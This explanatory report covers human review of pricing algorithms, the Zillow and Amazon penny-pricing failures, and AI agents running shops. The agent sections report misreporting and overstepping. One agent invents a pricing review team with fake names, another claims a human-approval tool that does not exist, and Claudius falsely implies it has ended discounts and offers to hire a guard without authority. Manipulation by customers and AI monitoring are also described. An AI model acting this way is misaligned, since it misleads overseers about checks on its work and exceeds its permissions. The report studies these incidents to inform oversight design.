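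The experiment lasted eight working days and covered more than 2,000 quotes with over 4,000 lines, each for one product. For a random selection of quotes, the company's sales system in effect checked the salesperson's price by showing them the price from their own model. The salesperson could accept that price, adjust it or keep their original one.

Profit per line was $10.95 (11%) higher on quotes with a recommendation, which came to more than $26,000 over the eight days. The gain probably came from consistency, because the model had no market information that the salesperson lacked. Seeing the recommendation moved salespeople's quotes closer to the prices they would usually charge, and profit rose because of how clients responded to the new prices.

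Eight days is too short to show whether clients who paid more took later orders elsewhere. Each salesperson also priced some quotes with recommendations and some without, so what they learned from the recommendations may have affected the other quotes and made the measured effect too small.

The researchers then simulated having the models price quotes without salespeople. Expected profit was 4.9% higher than with the salespeople's own prices, and 7.8% higher if another model assigned each quote to either the salesperson or the pricing model, depending on which it predicted would earn more. Salespeople did better than the models on complex orders, such as those with many items or with metal that needed processing. They could also notice things that no database recorded, such as a client's urgency on the phone.

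The simulated 4.9% and the measured 11% are not directly comparable, because the simulation relied on an estimate of how clients would respond to different prices. The two simulated figures share a method, and the difference between them suggests that people added value when they priced a selected part of the work. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer also cite research on sales forecasts in which large human adjustments improved accuracy and small ones did not. If the same is true of prices, a company could save staff time by discouraging small changes and leaving unusual orders to staff.

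### Store managers and local lenders

Letting staff set prices doesn't guarantee better ones, although their local knowledge is the usual argument for it. *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* reports an experiment in which a large Chinese pharmacy chain let store managers adjust the prices of certain products. Managers started doing so after two months and tended to raise the prices of drugs that were already expensive. The stores lost significant sales and revenue as a result, with the largest losses among less-experienced managers and in stores with little competition.

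Poor incentives can't easily explain the lost revenue. The chain paid managers a share of what their stores earned, according to Gies Business (2024), the University of Illinois business school where one of the researchers works. Managers who reduced revenue therefore also reduced their own pay.

But lower revenue does not always mean lower profit. In an invented example, a store buys a drug for ¥70 a pack and sells ten packs at ¥100, for revenue of ¥1,000 and a profit of ¥300. If the manager raises the price to ¥110 and sells eight packs, revenue falls to ¥880 but profit rises to ¥320. The chain would need to know the effect on profit to judge how costly the managers' decisions were, and it might also care about patients who went without a drug.

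The two-month wait matters when designing similar tests. A two-week experiment would have shown almost no effect from giving managers authority, because hardly anyone had used it by then.

*The Effectiveness of Field Price Discretion* estimates that local sales staff at a car lender raised profit by about 11% on average when they adjusted the lender's prices. A central system that used the lender's data to optimise prices could have raised profit by up to another 20%, to as much as 33% above its level without the local changes. Human adjustments can therefore improve on a company's existing prices and still be worse than good software. A company that compares its staff only with the old price list may overestimate what they add.

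### People prefer an algorithm they can override

A better algorithm does little for a company if its staff refuse to use it. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues tested whether people are more willing to use a pricing algorithm if they can override it. They paid 300 people in Düsseldorf and Potsdam to play a market game in which two sellers offered the same product to 60 simulated customers. Each customer would pay up to 4 and bought from the cheaper seller, and sellers with equal prices split the customers. Both sellers earned most over time if they kept their prices at 4.

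All participants played five games, each lasting many rounds. A third of them always set their own prices. Another third could hand all pricing to an algorithm for a whole game. The rest could choose to receive the algorithm's recommendations and override them in any round.

| Participants' options | Chose the algorithm | Average market price, first game | Average market price, fifth game |
|---|---|---|---|
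| Set their own prices | Not available | 2.52 | 3.12 |
| Could hand over control | 53% | 3.16 | 2.72 |
| Could take advice and override it | 82% | 2.09 | 2.22 |

The option to override raised adoption of the algorithm by 29 percentage points, but people then overrode it so often that they lost much of its benefit. Sellers each earned 120 per round when both handed over control, compared with about 69 when both took advice that they could override.

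The algorithm's strategy was easy to disrupt. It charged 4 as long as both sellers had charged 4 in the previous round. If one seller undercut the other, the algorithm charged 1 as a punishment and went back to 4 only after both sellers had charged 1 in the same round. People who received a recommendation of 1 often charged more, perhaps because such a low price looked like a mistake, and each time this delayed the return to 4. One punishment phase lasted 21 rounds.

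These overrides were a failure of oversight from the sellers' point of view, but they benefited customers, because the algorithm had learned to keep prices high without any explicit agreement between the sellers. People in the game lowered prices by departing from the algorithm's strategy, although they weren't trying to protect customers. Whether human involvement helped therefore depends on whose interests the company or a regulator wants it to serve.

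Sele and Chugunova (2022) similarly found, in *Putting a Human in the Loop*, that people used an algorithm's recommendations more when they could adjust them, but that their adjustments made the final decisions worse.

A company can calculate how much harm from overrides it could accept in return for higher adoption. If an algorithm improves each decision by the same amount when people use it unchanged, and rivals do not react, the adoption rates from the market game imply that overrides are worth offering as long as they remove less than 1 − 53/82, or about 35%, of that improvement. If the company can require staff to use the algorithm, overrides no longer help by raising adoption, so they are worth offering only if they improve decisions.

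### How overrides change what the algorithm learns

Overrides also have a slower effect, which the Zalando experiments did not measure, on the sales data that an algorithm learns from. *Human-in-the-Loop Dynamic Pricing*, by Cohen, Chen, Miao and Wang, studies this effect using a theoretical model in which an algorithm recommends prices and managers can replace them. Charles River Associates, Cohen's firm, summarised the paper's findings in July 2026.

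A price override that loses money can still provide useful evidence about demand. In an invented example, a shop buys bags for €20 and sells 100 a week at the algorithm's price of €50, for a weekly profit of €3,000. The algorithm has never tried another price, so it has no evidence of how sales would change. A manager cuts the price to €40 for a week, and the shop sells 120 bags. Profit falls by €600 to €2,400.

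But the shop now has evidence that each extra euro on the price loses it two sales. If this holds at higher prices too, the most profitable price is €60, at which the shop would sell 80 bags and earn €3,200 a week. If the algorithm raises the price to €60, the shop will earn €200 a week more than before and recover the money lost through the manager's mistake in three weeks. The override therefore makes money overall if 20 weeks of the season remain, but loses money if only two remain.

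This is why early overrides are valuable in the model. Later, when there is less to learn and less time to use what is learned, overrides are most valuable when they correct an error in the algorithm's price.

An override can also increase the week's profit but mislead the algorithm. Suppose the manager knows that a festival will bring in shoppers who would buy 40 more bags at any price. They raise the price to €60, sell 120 bags and make a profit of €4,800, compared with €4,200 if they had kept the price at €50. If nobody records the festival, the data show only that the shop sold 100 bags at €50 and 120 at €60. The algorithm could then estimate that higher prices increase sales and set the price far too high the following week.

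According to the summary, managers and software together can do better than either alone only if the managers' judgement differs enough from the algorithm's to improve learning and isn't so biased that it undermines the algorithm's value. If a manager changes a price from €50 to €51, the algorithm learns very little, because the expected loss of two sales would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. A manager who always discounts heavily provides plenty of information at first, but the shop keeps paying for the discounts long after the algorithm has learned from them.

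The summary gives no figures for how different or how biased managers can be before review stops helping. A company would have to find these limits in its own data, and it can't determine from the model alone whether its current managers are within them.

Rental owners who approve each price raise a related problem. *Human-in-the-Loop Contextual Bandits for Short-Term Rental Dynamic Pricing* (2026) concerns algorithms that learn which price works best in different circumstances. It represents the owner's decision as

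- the recommended price, with probability p(x);
- the owner's own price, with probability 1 − p(x),

where x stands for the circumstances, such as the season. If p(x) is 1, the algorithm has full control, and if it is 0, the owner ignores it.

The probability that an owner accepts a recommendation depends on the circumstances, so there may be plenty of evidence about the algorithm's prices in some situations and almost none in others. An owner who accepts every recommendation in winter but replaces every one in August will never find out how the August recommendations would have done. The data must also record which price guests saw. If the algorithm recommends €120, the owner charges €100 and a guest books, that booking is not evidence that €120 would have worked.

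Slow approval limits learning in a similar way. A hotel that keeps a room at the same price for 35 days learns only how well it sells at that price, however many new prices the algorithm recommends in the meantime.

Companies can avoid some of these problems by recording the recommended price, the price charged and the manager's reason for each override. In the festival example, a short note would let the algorithm separate the effect of the extra shoppers from the effect of the higher price. The shop could also vary some prices slightly at random, which would give a cleaner estimate of the effect of price because random changes are unrelated to anything the manager knows about demand.

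## Two pricing failures: Zillow's home purchases and Amazon's one-penny listings

Most overrides in hotels and shops change one price at a time, so a bad one costs little. The American property website Zillow and a large group of sellers on Amazon's UK site lost far more because a single policy or software fault changed thousands of prices. Former Zillow employees say they noticed the overpricing but could not stop it. On Amazon, prices fell to a penny within an hour on a Friday evening, before many sellers could react.

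### How Zillow priced homes

Zillow began buying homes in April 2018 through a service called Zillow Offers. It paid the owner in cash, made repairs and resold the home, and it planned to earn its money mainly from fees. The shareholders who later sued the company describe the original pricing process in their *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022):

1. Zillow's software estimated the home's current value. Zillow publishes these estimates, called Zestimates, for more than 100 million homes.
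2. Pricing analysts adjusted the estimate.
3. Other models predicted how long the home would take to sell and how its value would change by then, and Zillow made an initial offer.
4. An inspector listed the necessary repairs, and Zillow subtracted their cost to reach a final offer.

In February 2021, Zillow began using the Zestimate as its initial offer on some homes. This removed the pricing expert from that step, according to *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc.* (2022), from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington. By June, Zillow said about 900,000 homes were eligible for such an offer.

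### The add-on that analysts could not change

Early in 2021, Zillow was offering too little for homes. House prices were rising faster than its models predicted, so it made more on each home than it had planned but bought fewer homes. Its return on homes sold in the first quarter was about 5.5% before interest, well above its own target range of plus or minus 2%. Executives called this range a guardrail, but it was a target for the average result, unlike Zalando's guardrails, which limit each price.

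The account of what happened next comes mainly from five anonymous former employees, whose statements appear in the complaint alongside press reports. They describe Project Ketchup, a pun on "catch up", as a campaign to buy more homes. The company left its algorithm unchanged but raised the price that the software and the analysts had reached. A former data scientist said the first increase added about 4% to offers on average, and that by July the increases totaled 7% to 8%.

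A former acquisitions analyst said he could edit other values in his pricing spreadsheet but not the add-on. He recalled pricing a home at $800,000 and then seeing $75,000 added. He said about 10% of offers had an add-on at first, but 90% did by September. Zillow bought 1,856 homes in the first quarter of 2021, 3,805 in the second and 9,680 in the third.

The analyst told his manager that the add-ons were distorting values, but she did not follow up. Colleagues complained to the machine-learning team, who insisted that the system was working correctly. When the data scientist asked his boss about the risk of overpaying, he learned that the decision came from elsewhere and that the company was willing to take more risk.

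The analysts disagreed with the software's price and reported their disagreement, so these accounts do not describe automation bias. One analyst also had a reason to value homes correctly, because Zillow judged him partly on his accuracy. But the people who could remove the add-on were behind on their purchase targets.

Court papers differ on who applied the add-ons. The same court's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc.* (2024) describes purchasing managers raising the algorithm's prices by up to 7%, while the former employees describe a value coded into the system. Both could be accurate if managers chose the add-on and the software applied it.

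No court has decided whether these allegations are true. In 2022 the judge had to assume that they were, because he was deciding only whether the case could continue. An appeals court allowed the case to proceed as a class action in September 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear Zillow's appeal in October 2026, as KSL's *US Supreme Court won't hear Zillow's bid to escape investor class action* reports. Zillow then agreed to settle without admitting wrongdoing.

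### Zillow's explanation

Zillow paused new home purchases in October 2021, blaming a shortage of labour and a backlog of renovations. Two weeks later it announced that it would close its home-buying business, Zillow Offers. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, now gave a different main reason: "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated" (Fortune, 2021). In a letter to shareholders, Zillow said it expected its return on each home to fall by about 12 percentage points between the second and fourth quarters, to a loss of 5% to 7% (ZDNet, *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*, 2021).

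This explanation is partly compatible with the employees'. The acquisitions analyst believed that the add-ons reflected where the machine-learning team expected prices to be in 60 to 90 days, though he couldn't give a specific basis for this. If he was right, managers had good reason to raise offers in spring, when the models' estimates were too low, but they did so for too long or by too much. The data scientist didn't think Zillow removed the add-on even after it was clear the company would reach its purchase target.

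Zillow's published accuracy checks would not have shown whether it was overpaying for the homes it bought. In February 2021 its chief analytics officer said that when owners refused an offer and sold elsewhere, the sale price was within 1% of Zillow's offer. That comparison leaves out every home Zillow bought. Suppose ten homes are each worth $400,000, and Zillow offers $380,000 for five of them and $420,000 for the other five. The average offer is exactly right, but if only the owners with the higher offers accept, Zillow overpays by $20,000 on every home it buys.

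Auditing a sample of accepted offers would have been a better check. Zillow could also have compared each final offer with the analyst's own price, which it already had, before any resale. The analyst took part in reviews of homes that had failed to sell after 60 or 90 days, and said he always found that his own price would have worked. This is weak evidence, because he was judging his own work.

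Waiting for profits to fall was too slow a check on pricing. Zillow still reported a return of nearly 6% on homes sold in the second quarter, when the larger add-ons began. Many of those homes had probably been bought earlier, at lower prices.

### What Zillow lost

Zillow reduced the stated value of its homes by about $304 million in the third quarter of 2021 because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for (Zillow Group, 2021). It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it had yet to buy. Pausing new purchases did not cancel the contracts it had already signed, and it still bought 8,594 homes that quarter. It also announced that it would lay off a quarter of its staff.

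Inman (2021), a property news site, reports a third-quarter loss of $422 million for the whole Homes segment, which also sold closing services. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reports a loss of more than $380 million for Zillow Offers. Both figures cover the quarter of the $304 million write-down and overlap with it, so the figures can't be added together.

The two amounts Zillow announced total $544 million to $569 million. Spread over the roughly 18,000 homes it bought in the second half of the year, that is about $30,000 to $32,000 each. Zillow was trying to sell 7,000 homes for about $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each, so the loss was between 7% and 8% of a typical home's price. This is about the same as the average add-on the data scientist described. The match supports the employees' account but doesn't prove it, because continued growth in house prices could have covered the add-on. The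 shareholders also allege that Zillow cut what it paid contractors, who then refused jobs. The resulting backlog would have left the company holding homes longer as the market changed.

Zillow's shares fell by 32% in two days. According to *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action* (Stempel, 2026), the company agreed in October 2026 to pay shareholders $212.5 million, subject to a judge's approval, with insurance covering about $48 million. Zillow Group (2026) puts its own cost at $165 million. The payment settles claims that Zillow misled shareholders, so it doesn't measure how much the company overpaid for homes.

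### One penny on a Friday evening

RepricerExpress, a tool made by a company in Derry, automatically changes sellers' Amazon prices to keep them competitive. Between 7pm and 8pm on 12 December 2014, it cut some users' prices on Amazon's UK site to as little as 1p. The company had advertised the tool as "risk free and safe in every way", according to Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014).

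Fortune (2014) attributes the fault to a loop in which the tool kept lowering prices. Such a loop can arise, for example, if two sellers each tell their software to charge 5% less than the other. If both start at £20, the first seller drops to £19, the second to £18.05 and the first to £17.15. After 14 cuts the price is below £10, and after about 150 it reaches a penny. Software can make that many changes in minutes. RepricerExpress was still investigating the cause when it apologised.

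Business Insider's *Up To 75 Million Items Were Slashed To 1p* (2014) reports an estimate that up to 75 million items and about 2,000 sellers were affected. The estimate should be treated with caution because it comes from Feedvisor, a competitor of RepricerExpress.

Shoppers noticed quickly and told others on Twitter. Sellers found out when penny orders started to arrive, according to EcommerceBytes' *Amazon Sellers Forced to Honor Penny Sales after Repricing Glitch*. Business Insider's *Amazon's Penny Pricing Glitch Nearly Ruined This Company* reports that one company was at its Christmas party at the time.

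RepricerExpress had a fix in place by 8pm (ChannelX, 2014), but its chief executive said that restoring the old prices took a few more hours (Bold, 2014). One seller told EcommerceBytes that he had lost £100,000 of stock within two hours.

Amazon cancelled most of the orders and did not penalise the sellers. It could cancel only orders that had not left the warehouse, according to the marketing company Tinuiti, and had not said it would compensate sellers for the rest. The video games retailer Go2Games had already shipped goods worth £10,990.78. Judith Blackford, who sold fancy dress, said she had lost about £20,000 and that Amazon was still sending out orders after she asked it to cancel them (London Loves Business).

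The sellers therefore bore the loss on goods that had shipped. Amazon also kept its fees, which could exceed the penny the customer had paid (Van Looveren, 2014, *Software error sparked exceptional Amazon sales*). Some of the sellers' figures date from the first few days, before sellers could know how many orders Amazon would cancel, so their final losses may have been smaller.

### The cost of delay

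If a wrong price brings in r orders an hour and loses l on each, and the shop takes t hours to find and stop it, the loss is

r × l × t.

If the shop gets 500 orders an hour and loses £15 on each, it loses £7,500 in an hour and £180,000 in a day. For this estimate, the shop should use the number of orders it would get at the wrong price, which may be many times its usual number. It can leave out orders it cancels, so if it cancels four in five, it loses £1,500 in the first hour.

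By the same formula, a shop that can afford to lose £1,000 has eight minutes to act. Neither someone reviewing a daily sample of prices nor a manager who had to see an email, find a laptop and log in could respond that fast.

Zillow had more time, but each error was much larger. In the third quarter it bought about 105 homes a day. At a loss of $30,000 per home, each day's delay cost about $3.2 million, and waiting 60 days to see which homes had failed to sell cost about $190 million. Speed did not prevent human review, since a person could easily have checked the add-ons within a day.

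### Floors, limits and halts

A price floor reduces the loss on each order, while an automatic halt shortens the time during which orders go through at the wrong price. The table shows the effect of both on the shop with 500 orders an hour, assuming it cancels none.

| Protection | Loss per order | Time until the shop stops selling | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, found the next day | £15 | 24 hours | £180,000 |
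| None, found within an hour | £15 | 1 hour | £7,500 |
| Price floor | £3 | 1 hour | £1,500 |
| Automatic halt | £15 | 6 minutes | £750 |
| Both | £3 | 6 minutes | £150 |

A price floor and a halt can both work as escalation rules. If the software proposes a price below the floor, the old price stays in place until a person approves the new one. When a halt is triggered, a person must decide whether to restart the whole system. The floor should be in a different system from the repricing tool, so that a fault in the tool can't also disable the floor.

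A limit on price changes must apply to the total change over a period, not to each change separately. In the example of the two sellers, every cut was 5%, so a rule that blocked single cuts above 20% would have let the price fall to a penny. A rule that the price may not fall more than 20% in 24 hours would have stopped it at £16.

Halting the repricing tool leaves the wrong prices online, so the halt should also restore the last approved prices or take the products off sale, and hold any unshipped orders.

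False alarms also cost money, but usually much less. If the shop normally earns £100 an hour, stopping for an hour by mistake costs £100, while failing to stop a real fault costs £7,500. Halting is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real fault is above 100/7,600, or about 1.3%. The shop should therefore accept many false alarms, though staff may turn the halt off if they become a nuisance.

The next table gives possible rules for a marketplace seller and a company that buys homes. The numbers are examples, and each company should set its own based on how much a delay would cost.

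| Guardrail | Marketplace seller | Home buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Price limit | No price below cost plus fees | No offer more than 2% above the analyst's price |
| Maximum change | No fall of more than 20% in 24 hours | No rise of more than one percentage point a month in the average add-on |
| Automatic halt | Stop sales if 1% of products reach the floor within ten minutes | Stop new offers if one home in ten goes on sale for less than it cost |
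| Person to call | Someone who can suspend all listings, with a deputy for evenings and holidays | Someone who can stop purchases and has no purchase target |

The 2% limit would have sent the $800,000 home to a person for review, because its add-on was more than 9%. But managers who can set an add-on can often also raise the limit, so a company that buys homes would need someone outside the purchasing team to approve any change to it.

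A marketplace seller needs contacts at other companies too. In 2014, RepricerExpress had to correct the prices and Amazon had to cancel the orders, so a seller who reached only one of them could still lose stock. The person on call should have phone numbers for both companies and permission to take the products off sale before either one answers.

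## AI agents running a shop

RepricerExpress could only change prices, so a price floor would have contained most of the damage it did. An AI agent, which is a language model connected to tools, can also choose stock, bargain with customers and request payment. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, put such an agent in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. They called the trial Project Vend.

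The evidence from this trial and later ones covers profits, counts of concessions to customers and individual incidents, but not error rates. The trials were small, and the two companies wrote most of the accounts themselves. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with total sales of a little over $14,000. Customers at each site usually tried to trick the agents several times a day, which Andon Labs welcomed as free testing. An ordinary shop would probably face fewer attempts, but from people who meant to keep the goods.

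### What the agent controlled

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (June 2025) covers the first phase, which lasted about a month. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and had instructions to make a profit without letting its balance fall below zero. It decided what to stock, when to reorder and what to charge, and it could change prices at the checkout. It also dealt with customers, nearly all Anthropic employees, on Slack.

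Andon Labs staff did the physical work of restocking the shop for an hourly fee. They also acted as its wholesaler, though the agent was not told this. In its account, Anthropic mentions no one who had to approve a price or a discount before it took effect.

### Errors in prices and payments

The shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius sold metal cubes below cost. An employee had jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, and others began ordering metal cubes too. Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost, then bought many of them for more than it was charging.

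Employees also talked Claudius into issuing discount codes, lowering prices it had already quoted and giving some goods away. One employee asked why it offered a 25% staff discount when 99% of its customers were staff. Claudius agreed that this was a problem and announced an end to discount codes, but was offering them again within days. A reviewer would have had to check the prices customers later paid to find that the error had not been corrected, as Claudius's reply suggested it had.

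For a time, Claudius told customers to send money to a Venmo account that it had made up. It also missed chances to profit, an error that a price floor can't prevent. For example, it did not take up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, and it raised only one price in response to high demand.

Andon Labs describes larger mistakes at its machines. Some may come from the same trial, because one agent signed an email "Vendings and Stuff", the name of Claudius's business. In a promotion that priced everything at $1, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for a dollar. It also offered $50 of store credit for $1. When a customer asked for a thousand of these credits, the agent promised him $50,000 of credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. Andon Labs calls this a direct loss of $49,000, more than three times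 the total sales of all seven machines. But store credit costs a shop money only when the customer spends it, so a shop can avoid most of the loss by cancelling the credit in time.

The agent saw only customers' names on Slack, so another customer copied the profile of an Andon Labs employee and persuaded it to sell MacBooks for $5 each. Separately, a customer claimed to have a $1 million budget for new algorithms, and the agent wrote to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) about licensing some.

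| Error | Who noticed | What stopped or corrected it |
|---|---|---|
| Metal cubes priced below cost | Not reported | A tool, in the second phase, that always showed Claudius what each item had cost |
| Discounts on request | A customer, in the case of the staff discount | Nothing lasting at first; better prompts helped later |
| Payments to an invented account | Not reported | Not reported; the second phase added a tool that creates payment links |
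| Promotion at $1 | Someone who asked whether the shop could afford it | The agent asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled orders |
| MacBooks at $5 | Not reported | A person, who still had to complete every purchase |
| Email to MIT | A human reviewer | The reviewer, who did not let it go out |

The last two errors are the best evidence for human approval, because the check came before the shop sent any money or message. Andon Labs plans to keep a person in charge of high-stakes actions until it is confident that its systems can withstand such tricks.

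The discount and the promotion are weaker evidence because in both cases the agent reconsidered only after someone challenged it. Andon Labs found that reminders from its staff or from well-meaning customers helped keep agents on track. An ordinary shop can't rely on customers to report prices that are too low, since shoppers who spotted the prices on the night of the penny listings told each other.

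### An AI manager

A second Anthropic report, also titled *Project Vend* (2025), followed in December and covers several more months. Anthropic replaced the agent's model with newer ones and opened shops in New York and London. Claudius could now compare suppliers in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. Anthropic still gave it no way to pay for purchases, so that it would always check with a person first. Weeks in which the business lost money became rare.

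Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second AI agent called Seymour Cash. Cash set sales targets and told Claudius that it had to approve every financial decision and that margins could not fall below 50%. It refused more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many.

After Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled. A discount usually costs a shop part of the price, while a refund costs it the whole price. Suppose that the shop had been losing D on discounts, F on free items, R on refunds and C on store credits, and that the average size of each did not change. Total concessions then fell only if

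0.8D + 0.5F > 2R + C.

In a hypothetical example, if the shop had been losing $500 on discounts, $100 on free items, $200 on refunds and $100 on credits, it would save $450 but give away an extra $500. Anthropic doesn't publish the actual amounts, so outsiders can't tell whether the savings or the extra giveaways were larger. It says the business may have started to make money despite the manager.

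Cash may not have caused all of the changes. Anthropic was also improving the agents' prompts, and the employees were growing tired of asking for deals. Some of the extra refunds may have gone to customers whose goods never arrived, and a busier shop would have more such customers anyway.

Anthropic considers required procedures one of the most effective changes it made. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius had to research the price and delivery time before replying. Its prices and delivery estimates went up, but both were more realistic. This probably worked better than adding a manager, Cash, because it gave Claudius information it would otherwise have lacked. Cash ran on the same underlying model and, in Anthropic's view, had many of the same blind spots. A second reviewer in Michigan who used the same wage averages as the first would have had a similar problem. But Anthropic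 did not test each change separately, so its ranking is a judgement rather than a measured result.

Neither agent noticed that one proposed contract was illegal. An employee asked to lock in a price for onions to buy in January. Cash suggested 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. The shop would pay the customer the difference if the January price was higher, and the customer would pay the shop if it was lower. At $0.80 a pound, for example, the shop would owe $60. The shop would have been betting on the price of onions with no profit margin. Another employee then pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts, and Cash cancelled the plan.

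People also had to correct the agents about who had authority. When an employee reported thefts from the fridge, Claudius tried to hire that person as a guard for $10 an hour. A colleague pointed out that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone and that the wage was below California's minimum. Employees also manipulated a vote on a name for the AI manager, and Claudius announced that one of them had been elected chief executive. The people running the trial had to restore Cash to the role. An approval rule gives little protection if customers can change who approves financial decisions.

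Anthropic later let reporters at the Wall Street Journal test the setups from both phases, and they also found ways to get free goods.

### When the agent describes its own supervision

An agent can also mislead people about whether anyone has checked its prices. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, asked one agent who made sure its prices were fair. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, described a nonexistent four-person pricing team in which at least two people reviewed every change, and it gave four names when he asked for them.

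In another case, an agent running on GPT-5 claimed to have a tool that filled an Amazon cart and then stopped so that a person could place the order. It described in detail how the tool worked, but the tool did not exist either. A company should therefore confirm approvals from records that the agent can't write or change.

To catch such problems, Andon Labs has other AI agents read short, overlapping stretches of an agent's messages and report anything suspicious as it happens. Another model occasionally analyses longer stretches of the agent's history. Staff also read almost every conversation with customers, which is possible only because the network is small. Andon Labs acknowledges that the agents reading short stretches often can't tell whether a statement is true. For example, they could read the description of the pricing team without knowing who worked there. The agent's recorded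 reasoning would have helped in this case, because it included a note that there were no real names to give. Andon Labs doesn't publish the share of errors that its AI monitors catch.

Staff also issued refunds by hand, and they were not always available. During one delay of at least half an hour, customers waited while an AI manager wrote a long series of notes about a "nuclear" payment crisis. The agent still could not pay out money on its own, so refunds depended on someone being on duty.

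### The shop with a corporate card

In 2026 Andon Labs leased a shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, and gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and instructions to make a profit, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026). That article and Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) both report that Luna decides what to sell and how much to charge. Fortune (2026) describes a lead agent with subordinate agents for purchasing, customer messages and logistics.

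*On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market post in the voice of the AI agent Luna, describes Luna making dozens of decisions a day, including on prices and orders, most of them without human input. According to the post, Luna refers broken tools and strategic questions to what it calls "the Board". Luna's account is weak evidence of how the shop works, because another Andon Labs agent made up a pricing team.

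Claudius could not pay for its purchases, but Luna has a payment card. Luna ordered 1,000 toilet covers for the staff bathroom and put 999 of them up for sale. The order probably cost little, but a rule that sent unusually large orders to a person could have stopped it.

The shop also had trouble taking money. Two visitors tried to buy something in June while Luna was offline. The employee on duty could not accept cash, card, PayPal or Venmo because nobody had authorised staff to take payments. The visitors spent about two weeks exchanging emails with Luna, and the payment links it sent them failed. Payment links had been one of the improvements in Project Vend's second phase.

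That summer, Luna recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The management logs show how much people guided the decision. TIME reported them in *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026), and The Indian Express summarised them in *In a first, AI boss fires human employee in US* (2026). Luna had written an employee handbook, but it later dropped out of the model's working memory. An Andon Labs staff member prompted Luna to look it up, and Luna first recommended a formal warning. The staff member then mentioned earlier conversations about the lateness and asked whether the employee was "really the right fit". Luna recommended dismissal only after this question, which Petersson admitted was leading.

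People at Andon Labs reviewed Luna's recommendation and carried it out. Their approval was more than a token one, since Andon Labs formally employs the shop's workers and could have refused. But the review was not an independent check, because the company had already steered Luna towards that recommendation. A record that showed only the recommendation and the approval would overstate Luna's part in the decision.

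The Indian Express reports that the shop's balance fell from $100,000 to $61,186 in its first five months, an average of about $7,800 a month. Petersson told TIME that Luna's business decisions and management had contributed to the losses. The balance doesn't show how much of the loss came from bad prices, because it also reflects money spent on opening the shop and on any unsold stock. The Next Web names Claude Sonnet 4.6 as Luna's model, while Andon Labs says Luna was running Claude Opus 4.8 at the time of the dismissal.

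### Orders from customers' AI agents

Merchants also have to decide how to handle customers who use AI agents. In the 2026 survey, Visa asked merchants whether they were ready for payments that AI assistants start on a person's behalf. 19% had a solution in place, about the same as the share accepting cryptocurrency (17%). Another 32% were in the early stages of implementing one, 31% were exploring or planning it, and 15% had no plans.

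Among large merchants, 28% had solutions in place, compared with 12% of small and medium-sized ones. Members of the Merchant Risk Council were more cautious than other merchants, and 46% had neither plans nor solutions. They reported an average of 5.2 types of fraud attack in the past year, compared with 3.8 for other large firms, but the survey does not show that this explains their caution.

The question was about accepting these payments, so a merchant who answered yes may still have no procedure for reviewing a suspicious one. Visa lists fraud involving AI agents among the new threats facing fraud teams. Some familiar fraud signals may also become less useful. If an agent places an order from a server abroad, an honest purchase could look like one made with a stolen card, because the internet address and the card belong to different countries. Phoning the customer could confirm that they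 use an agent, but the analyst would also need to ask whether they had authorised this purchase at this price.

A fraud model trained on orders that people placed themselves may give poorly calibrated scores to orders from agents. A merchant could test this by marking agent orders in its records and drawing a separate audit sample from them. If agents place only a few hundred orders a month, a 2% sample of all orders would include too few of theirs to tell a 1% fraud rate from a 5% one.
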